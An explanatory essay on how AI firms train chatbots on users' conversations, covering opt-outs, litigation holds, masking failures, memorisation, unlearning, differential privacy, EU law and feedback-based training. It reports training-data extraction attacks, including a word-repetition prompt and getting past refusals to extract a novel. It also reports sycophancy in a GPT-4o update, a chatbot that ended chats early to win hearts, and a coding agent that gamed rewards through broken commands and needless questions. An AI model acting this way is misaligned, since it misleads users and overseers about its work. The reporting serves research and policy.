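Ruth would have done better with Claude on the same dates. Anthropic promises that turning off the setting stops future training on previous chats as well as new ones, and that it will not train future models on a deleted chat. But it says the data stay in training runs already in progress and in finished models. Because she gave a thumbs-down, Anthropic could also keep the associated data for five years. With Gemini, turning off Keep Activity covers only future chats, and Google would keep for up to three years any chat a reviewer had already read, disconnected from her account. Microsoft's opt-out also covers only future conversations.

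Anthropic can keep its promise about older chats only if it can still tell which de-identified copies came from Ruth. De-identification therefore conflicts with withdrawal. Removing the link between Ruth and a copy makes it harder for staff to find out who she is, but it also means she can't withdraw that copy. A company could reduce the conflict by keeping the link for a fixed period, in a system that reviewers and engineers can't access, and deleting it only after users have had time to object.

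The GDPR gives Ruth a partial remedy for a copy that is no longer linked to her. Under Article 11, a company that can no longer identify someone need not honour an erasure request unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Ruth could send OpenAI the wording of her letter and ask it to search for matching text. She would need to have kept her own copy, which few people who delete a chat for privacy would think to do.

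### The court order that suspended deletion

For more than four months in 2025, a court order prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for training on their articles without permission, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of its API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu products, or developers whose agreements already barred OpenAI from storing anything.

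OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and the order did not lead it to use them for training. It also appealed the order. Its obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it was still storing some data from April to September 2025, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If Ruth had lived in Boston and deleted her letter in June 2025, OpenAI might still have had it that autumn.

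The publishers also wanted to read conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that they asked the court in July 2025 for a sample of 120 million, and that OpenAI offered 20 million with the personal details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

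In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied Wang: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a standing order limiting what the parties may do with evidence. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied and restricted the publishers' ability to copy and print the data. It also complains that the judge relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit.

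Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, leaving out business and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill adds that OpenAI also left out temporary and deleted chats, so people who had deleted a chat in time were better protected than people who had only opted out of training. If the full store held 20 billion conversations, the sample included one in 1,000, and someone with 200 conversations in those two years had about an 18 per cent chance that at least one went to the publishers' lawyers.

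In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. These dated from before the company began filtering out reproduced books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered anonymous ChatGPT conversations". For users, this order is more revealing than the first because it shows that large numbers of de-identified copies can accumulate outside the history that people see and delete.

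The publishers allege that OpenAI concealed such a store. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse the company of mischaracterising its collections of searchable, de-identified logs and of deleting or compressing billions of conversations. According to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), one collection allegedly held about 78 million conversations, which OpenAI is said to have used to check for infringement before the lawsuit began. OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

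The dispute over preservation has ended and the first sample has been handed over, but the lawsuit continues. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that the parties were waiting for a ruling that could settle the main copyright claims without a trial.

### How often masking fails

The publishers' case also shows how hard it is to mask conversations without making them useless, because removing less leaves more for strangers to read. Сизов reports that, according to the publishers, OpenAI redacted so much of the sample of 20 million conversations that the court called it unusable.

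The public version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught 98 per cent of personal details in the company's main benchmark. Outsiders can test that version but not the adapted one that OpenAI runs on its own data, so they cannot say how well the filter works on ChatGPT conversations.

Even a high catch rate leaves many conversations partly exposed, because a single missed name can be enough to identify someone. If a filter catches each detail with probability r, and the misses are independent of one another, the chance that it cleans a conversation with n details completely is

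r^n.

A filter that catches 95 per cent of identifying details would remove all ten from a conversation containing ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 = 0.599). At 98 per cent, the figure is 82 per cent. Ruth's letter could easily contain ten: Martin's name, the head teacher's, a doctor's, the clinic's address and telephone number, a hospital number and several appointment dates. If 2 million of the 20 million sampled conversations had ten details each, a filter that caught 98 per cent would miss at least one detail in about 366,000 of them.

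In practice, misses are not independent. A filter that fails to recognise an uncommon name once will probably miss it throughout the conversation. More conversations would then be completely clean than the formula predicts, but the failures would repeatedly affect the same people, such as those whose names follow conventions the filter handles badly.

Other companies publish less about how accurate their filters are. Microsoft says it removes names and similar details and blurs faces in images. The Stanford researchers found that it excluded uploaded files from training in May 2025, but it now lists them among its training data, so its filters have more material to screen.

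#### Identifying someone from context

A perfect filter would still leave Ruth's job and her brother's illness. About one person in 8,000 in Britain has Huntington's disease, so someone with two siblings has roughly a one in 4,000 chance that one of them has it. If a country has 10,000 chemistry teachers, two or three would have a sibling with the disease. Very probably only one of those teachers works at the only secondary school in a small town.

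Language models are good at this kind of inference. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues tested them on comments by real Reddit users. The best model guessed attributes such as location, income and sex correctly up to 85 per cent of the time, and models could still infer such attributes after a text anonymisation tool had processed the comments. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2024), by Rui Xin and colleagues, found that a commercial tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a set of medical texts. Neither study tested OpenAI's filter, but both tested tools that also work mainly by removing identifiers.

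Attackers can also combine such clues with a web search. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews, without the participants' names, that its chatbot had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available AI models that could search the web. The models linked six of them to particular scientific papers, and in some cases this identified the person. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work. A teacher with no public profile would be harder for a stranger to identify, but a local newspaper story about a fundraising walk for Martin's clinic could provide the same kind of link.

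Human readers can also identify people from their conversations. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing conversations for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one user from the material they were shown.

### Whether a model can repeat a conversation

A copy of a conversation inside a model is harder to find than a masked file, and most conversations are not copied into the model in any ordinary sense. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights could hold about 32 gigabytes, while its training text might take up 60,000 gigabytes. The model cannot keep all of that text, so it matters which passages it keeps.

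Repetition in the training data is one of the strongest influences on whether a model memorises a passage. In an early test, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and checked the 1,800 that looked most likely to be memorised. They confirmed 604 memorised passages, including one person's name, email address, telephone number and postal address. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. Later work by Carlini's group found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage appears many times in the training data, and when the attacker supplies more of the text that precedes it.

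Safety training did not stop ChatGPT from revealing memorised training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it stop and write out other text. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 passages that matched text on the web, and nearly 17 per cent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. OpenAI has since blocked that prompt.

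A. Feder Cooper and colleagues showed in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77 and 70 per cent of the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96 per cent in one run, after the researchers got round its refusals. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 per cent before refusing to continue.

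The novel and quotations from it may appear thousands of times in these models' training data. Ruth's letter would probably appear once, and an outsider would not know its opening words. The books therefore show what models can store, but the risk to a single private letter is much lower.

*Extracting alignment data in open models*, a 2025 study by Federico Barbero and colleagues, is closer to Ruth's case because it looked at post-training, the stage at which companies would most likely use her conversation. When given little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, open models wrote out requests much like those used to train them. Many differed from the originals by a few words or numbers, and counting these near copies revealed at least ten times as much leakage as looking for exact matches. A version of Ruth's letter with "Wednesdays" in place of "Thursdays" would expose Martin just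 as badly. However, users of a hosted chatbot cannot normally type that marker, and the study used models whose training examples were public.

There appears to be no public case of an outsider extracting an identifiable person's conversation from a commercial chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers usually confirm an extraction by finding the same text in a known source. Private conversations have no such source, so a successful extraction could easily be mistaken for something the model invented.

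### Unlearning

If OpenAI has trained a model on Ruth's letter, the sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. Researchers in machine unlearning are looking for methods that take less computation and still produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the letter.

In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. To remove one item's influence, the company retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 equal parts, that takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The method guarantees that the item's influence is gone, but it would suit a large chatbot badly because each model learns from much less data.

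Most work on making language models forget text therefore adjusts the finished model. A simple method reverses the usual training on the text to be forgotten, making its words less probable, while continuing to train on other text to keep the model useful. To test such methods, Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called TOFU around 200 invented authors. They trained models on 20 questions and answers about each author, tried to make them forget some of the authors, and compared them with models never trained on those authors. None of the methods they tested produced a close match.

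Other tests suggest that the information often stays in the weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, and found that the models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts. The models then recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data.

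Removing knowledge more thoroughly takes more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate the result. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch without the data, but making it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. No company would do that for one letter. It might do so for a large batch of requests, or simply leave the conversations out of its next model, as Anthropic promises.

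Filtering the model's output takes much less computing power. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write certain people's names. A filter like that can protect someone whose name is known, but Ruth's masked letter contains no name to block.

### Differential privacy

Unlearning tries to repair a model after training. Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect it. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one includes Ruth's letter and the other doesn't. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

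P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

ε (epsilon) sets how much the letter can change the odds of any result, and smaller values protect better. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. At every step of training, the developer caps how far each example can move the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide the effect that remains.

At an epsilon of 0.5, including the letter in the training data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, ignoring delta. If an outsider thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI trained on the letter, nothing the model does could raise that estimate above about 62 per cent.

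Ruth may have written 20 conversations that mention Martin. A guarantee for single conversations then protects her much less, because the effects can add up. For k conversations the bound becomes k × ε, so with an ε of 0.5, 20 conversations give 10. The factor e^10 is about 22,000, so an outsider who started from an even chance could in principle become 99.995 per cent sure. Delta grows too, by a factor of about 267,000. These are worst-case figures, and the actual leakage may be far smaller, but the company could no longer promise Ruth anything useful.

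The remedy is to treat everything one person writes as a single record, which is called user-level privacy. The developer limits the combined effect of Ruth's 20 conversations and adds noise to match. Keeping all 20 requires about 20 times as much noise, so the developer may instead use fewer conversations from each person. This still does not fully protect Martin, because his diagnosis appears in two records if his wife and his sister both write about it from their own accounts.

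The noise that differential privacy adds during training makes models worse. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained from the start with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma was trained on documents, and its guarantee applies to stretches of 1,024 tokens, so it protects individual passages rather than everything a person has written.

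None of the companies in the table appears to report using differential privacy when it trains a chatbot on conversations, though they have the expertise. Google uses it to train the models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard, and Apple uses it to learn which kinds of custom emoji people request. Those tasks need only patterns that many people share. Ruth's complaint about a condescending letter to a head teacher is valuable because it is unusual, and differential privacy is best at hiding unusual contributions.

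### When the law treats the data as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if OpenAI's masked copy is anonymous, Ruth has no right to see it or have it erased. Similarly, Google tells users that their Gemini settings do not control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

The leading judgment is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority that deals with failing banks, wrote off the shares of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether it owed them compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultants Deloitte, who had no key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection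 Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court overturned the EDPS's decision.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on two grounds and sent the case back. It held that the comments were personal data, with no need to study their content or effects further, because a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. It also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments. But it agreed with the SRB that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, and may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned.

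Under the ruling, a masked letter in Project Lily might be anonymous for a contractor but personal data for OpenAI. It would not be anonymous for a contractor who could identify Ruth from the memories summary and the rare disease. It is harder to decide whether the copy that OpenAI has separated from her account is anonymous. The legal test depends on which means of identification anyone is reasonably likely to use, and OpenAI may still hold her account, her memories and other letters in the same style.

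Regulators have disagreed about whether a model itself can contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores only fragments of words and the relations between them, so people can exercise their rights over its input and output but not over the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected that as a general rule and required a case-by-case assessment. It treats a model as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that the model could reveal such data in reply to a query, whether or not the user meant to obtain them.

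A company that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence. The EDPB asks regulators to look at how the company chose and cleaned its data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model held up against known attacks. These include extraction and membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Later extraction results have strengthened the EDPB's position. In a copyright case in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court took a similar view, holding that song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce were present in the models' weights.

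On this test, the risk that a model would repeat Ruth's letter might well be insignificant. But OpenAI would have to show the same for everyone in the training data, including people whose details appear many times, which is far more difficult. The EDPB accepts that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's later use. If the model is not anonymous, Ruth and Martin can ask OpenAI to erase their data from the model as well as from its files, and the available methods for removing data from a model have so far performed poorly in tests.

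## How much do users' conversations improve models, and who gains?

OpenAI cannot easily take Ruth's letter out of a model that has trained on it, so it matters how much training on it improved the model. People who defend training by default have to show that conversations supply something that paid raters, volunteers and machine-written text cannot. If a few thousand volunteers could supply equally useful data, training by default fails the necessity step in European law, and asking first would do users little harm. But an opt-in rule could leave everyone with a worse chatbot if no other source is nearly as useful as users' conversations.

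Ruth's conversation contains a request and a reaction. OpenAI can learn from the request what a carer might want from a chatbot, and from the thumbs-down that the draft failed. Most of the evidence is about either requests or reactions, and companies can replace requests more easily.

### Customers' requests in InstructGPT

The classic evidence on requests comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI taught GPT-3, which only continued the text it received, to do what people asked. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies. The requests came partly from contractors and partly from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models.

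| Training stage | Requests written by contractors | Requests from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote most of the early requests because GPT-3 was bad at following plain instructions, so few people sent it any. Once OpenAI had a first version that could follow them, customers supplied the rest. Customers account for about 59,000 of the 77,000 requests in the table.

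OpenAI was careful with this data by today's standards. It took at most 200 requests from each user ID, filtered out personal details and left out customers who had built products on its models. Every time Playground users switched to an InstructGPT model, a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their requests. The researchers say they used only Playground data because informed consent was easier to get there.

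Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. These results measure the effect of the whole training procedure, including the paid rankings, so they do not show how much the customers' requests contributed.

A comparison with public data gives a better idea of how much users' requests help. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to public collections favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and answering questions. These tasks made up about 18 per cent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about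 57 per cent. A company that never looked at real requests might therefore train for the wrong tasks.

But a version of the model trained only on the example answers also did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 models, and contractors had written 89 per cent of the requests in that set. Some contractors based their requests on the uses people described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Paid writers who knew roughly what customers wanted could therefore provide part of the benefit.

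Customers in the reward-model set also contributed only 5.35 requests each on average. That means there were about 5,000 of them, far fewer than use ChatGPT today.

### Measured gains from users' reactions

InstructGPT was trained on customers' requests, but paid workers judged its replies. Companies have since tried to learn from users' own reactions, and the clearest results come from coding tools. When programmers delete a suggestion, they show that they didn't want it, without having to rate it.

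#### Cursor

The coding company Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

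0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted about a fifth less often. A contractor could hardly have taught the model when to make a suggestion, because only the programmer knows what they were about to type.

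Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for faults and releases it, as often as every five hours. A live test comparing versions on real users showed modest gains. The share of edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The company says it uses real people because it can simulate a programmer's computer far more easily than the programmer.

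This kind of learning leaves little time to opt out. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that developers of coding agents still mostly extract feedback from old logs for a later round of training. Cursor's method, however, works best on reactions to the model it is currently training, so the data quickly become less useful. At one release every five hours, a user who opted out a month late, as Ruth did, could have contributed to as many as 144 versions. The waiting period that European regulators suggest before training would protect that user, but it would also make the data much less useful for this method.

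#### Tencent and GitHub

The largest published gain comes from the Chinese company Tencent. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers finally wrote where the model had made a suggestion. After a programmer moved on, software extracted the finished code and another model trimmed it to the part the programmer had needed at the time of the suggestion. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

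Some of that increase may have other causes. The team kept improving its methods during those months, and the paper does not describe randomly assigning developers to the old and new models for the main comparison. An increase is still credible because outside users also accepted a larger share of suggestions from the new model, 37.6 per cent against 25.0 per cent.

That second result weakens the case for training by default, because Tencent's model learned from the company's own staff and then worked better for people outside it. It also needed little data. About 10,000 developers made 273 requests each per day, so the 50,000 training examples amount to less than 2 per cent of one day's requests. In a separate test on the programming language Python, scores were still improving as the team increased the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000. More data probably does help, but the test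 doesn't show how much a model would gain from the billionth conversation.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has similarly reported "meaningful improvements" to its coding assistant, Copilot, from training on Microsoft employees' use of the tool. These included higher acceptance rates in several languages, but GitHub gave no figures. On 24 April 2026 it began training on individual customers' use as well, unless they opted out, so that the model would learn from a wider range of uses. That reason is fair, since Microsoft's staff surely do not write every kind of program. But GitHub has not shown how much it expects customers' use to add to the gains it had already reported from employees' use.

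GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that the company does not train on code stored in private repositories, but may train on snippets that Copilot processes while someone works in one. GitHub also kept the settings of people who had previously opted out.

#### Ordinary chat

Ruth's letter can't be tested by running it, as code can, but her follow-up messages may show what went wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, the collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Users tried again with a clarification or complaint in 26.5 per cent of their messages, and in 83 per cent of those after the fifth turn.

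The researchers, most of them at Meta, used these complaints to improve a small model with 8 billion weights. The model used each complaint to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply, and the researchers then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. A variant of the method scored several candidate replies against a summary of the user's past preferences. It won 77.9 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another AI model judges the replies, and beat every alternative they tried.

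They also report that the average score across four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but this gain came from synthetic conversations. No public collection shows people working through hard problems with a chatbot, so the team simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematical solutions.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) also trained on WildChat in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. A model often gives a better answer after it has seen the user's next message, and their method trains it to give that answer in the first place. Scores rose on standard tests of following instructions without falling elsewhere. Both studies support the claim that raw conversations can improve a chatbot, but the conversations they used came from volunteers.

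### When feedback misleads

Users' reactions are less reliable when the task has no clear right answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on replies rewritten to meet users' complaints. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. They also had a strong model answer the original requests with and without the complaint. An automatic scorer rated the answer written with the complaint as better 48 per cent of the time when the scorer was also given the complaint, but only 19 per cent of the time when it was not.

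Users' praise can be a harmful training signal. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise a chatbot for going along with improper requests, and sometimes used praise to coax it into fulfilling harmful ones. Praise is also rare. *WildReward* (2026) found it in about 1 per cent of follow-up messages, and found users complaining when a model had correctly refused them.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the fault lies partly with the AI judges. They asked models to repair flawed answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it. A small model fixed it in 53 per cent with the complaint and 26 per cent without it. In cases where only the repair that used the complaint worked, an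 AI judge picked that repair 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one.

If the study is right, many benchmarks understate how useful users' complaints are. Its evidence is weaker for real conversations than for the artificial errors it also tested, because human checkers agreed with the automatic verdicts only slightly more often than chance. The study also measured repairs to single replies, and a model that can use a complaint to repair one reply may not learn much from training on it.

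They also found that only 47.9 per cent of the complaints contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In their example of the other kind, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. Such a complaint is useful for personalisation, but training the general model on it would push vegan recipes on people who did not ask for them. Ruth's complaint about a condescending tone is probably one that should apply to everyone.

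#### Flattery and hearts

The best-known failure is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI later said that the update's changes, including an added reward based on users' clicks, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it relied on those users' reactions when it released the update.

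*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, one of the lead researchers on InstructGPT, as saying afterwards that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". But OpenAI still considers the signal often useful. To guard against misleading feedback, it promised to give more weight to its testers' judgement and planned, for some releases, an early trial open only to people who opted in.

Meta measured the same problem in a live experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, which gave this signal no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight. Each version answered at least a million requests.

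The moderate version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version that ignored hearts, and the heavy version received 28 per cent more. But people put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, so the larger gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the heavy one.

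The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The heavy version used the word in 2.8 per cent of replies, up from 0.72 per cent, and sometimes ended conversations before the user had finished. Its tone also became more bubbly, whereas Jin and colleagues found that 84.5 per cent of WildChat users preferred a serious, formal tone. The two groups used different chatbots, but the contrast suggests that the preferences of the few people who leave hearts are a poor guide to everyone else's.

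Cursor had similar problems with its Composer model. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Later it began asking needless questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor noticed and changed the rewards. Its researchers argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than a benchmark would, because people trying to get work done complain. That is convincing for code but less so for flattery, since people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain.

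### What could replace ordinary users' conversations

Much of the public evidence that conversations improve models comes from WildChat's volunteers, whose requests are also varied. Jin and colleagues measured how much the requests in several collections differed in meaning. WildChat scored 0.865, slightly above one widely used collection rated by paid annotators (0.848) and further above another (0.751). The main weakness of an archive like WildChat is that it records reactions to older models, and Liu and colleagues complain that researchers have no such logs for newer ones. A company could solve this with a standing group of volunteers who use each new version.

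**Paid people.** Contractors can write requests and rank replies, as they did for InstructGPT, but they have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong, and their contractors agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. Ruth knew at once that the draft was condescending, but a contractor who had never cared for a relative might have thought it polite. A company could avoid the guessing by paying carers to bring their own tasks and judge the results, whether or not it pays users in general.

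**Synthetic data.** Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, mainly to give it harder problems, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So even a company with a constant supply of real users relies heavily on invented tasks. Synthetic text can also replace private requests. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes training a generator with differential privacy on 180,000 real requests, then using only the requests it invents. Models trained on the invented requests performed about as well as models trained on the real ones. This would keep Ruth's wording out of the chatbot, but the company would still need real requests to train the generator.

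A company can also count what people ask for without training on what they wrote. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise conversations and group them by topic. Staff see the topics and how common each one is, but not the chats. OpenAI could learn in this way that many carers ask for help writing to their employers and often reject the drafts, then hire carers to write better ones. The method would work well for common requests but badly for rare faults, because a tool that protects privacy has to hide very small groups.

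These substitutes replace users' requests fairly well, but users' reactions to the newest model are harder to replace. A standing panel of volunteers comes closest. It could probably supply the tens of thousands of examples that Tencent used, but not the 400 million daily requests behind Cursor Tab.

### What the exclusion of business customers implies

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub do not train on business customers' conversations by default, but they still sell those customers the improved models. GitHub says that training on individuals' data "will improve model performance for all users". If so, a law firm with a business account benefits from the conversations of people like Ruth without contributing its own.

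This suggests that companies can do without much of the data they would like to have, though perhaps not without conversations altogether, because consumers' chats may fill the gap. Dong and colleagues argue that the most valuable knowledge is unpublished and "locked within private workflows", which is where business customers use these tools. Companies forgo training on that data because business customers would otherwise buy from someone else. Ruth's conversations are probably less valuable to OpenAI than a law firm's, but OpenAI doesn't have to negotiate with her to use them.

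A company could reply that consumers and businesses ask for similar things, so it needs to train on only one group. Tencent's results support this, since a model that learned from one company's staff also helped outsiders. But if learning carries over that easily, it should also carry over from volunteers to everyone else, at least for common tasks. The company would then have to argue instead that volunteers are a skewed sample.

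### Who gains

Ruth gains almost nothing from her own contribution. If she wants a less condescending letter, she can ask ChatGPT for one and get it within seconds, and a memory of her preference would help with the next letter. Training helps other people, who may get a better first draft months later. In published figures, the improvement ranges from a few per cent at Cursor to perhaps ten percentage points at Tencent, both for code.

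The company gains even when users gain little. Meta chose hearts partly because users who give more of them tend to keep using the chatbot. New users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, though this is only a correlation. The version of the chatbot that received the most hearts also scored lowest for helpfulness, so what pleases users in the moment, and may keep them coming back, can make the answers worse.

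Competitors may lose out. Dong and colleagues call data from real use a "strategic moat" because a better model attracts more users, whose corrections improve it further, and rivals without users cannot catch up. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related effect on companies that build products on someone else's model. Operating the product teaches them how to adapt that family of models, which makes it cheaper to stay than to switch.

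Unequal access to feedback also gives large companies an advantage on platforms that look neutral. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It had collected about 3 million votes when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated that companies with closed models received far more of the resulting data than the wider research community. The paper calls this "a significant competitive advantage".

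However, the market still looks competitive. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, and found that no single model dominated. Open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes handled more than 30 per cent of the tokens. But developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, while someone whose history and memories are in ChatGPT has more reason to stay.

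An opt-in rule might not strengthen the largest companies. If 5 per cent of users agreed, a rival with a million users would have 50,000 volunteers, far fewer than OpenAI. That would be a serious disadvantage if every extra conversation improved a model by the same amount. But the rival could collect enough data if most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred thousand good examples, as the small data sets in these studies suggest it might.

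### The missing experiment

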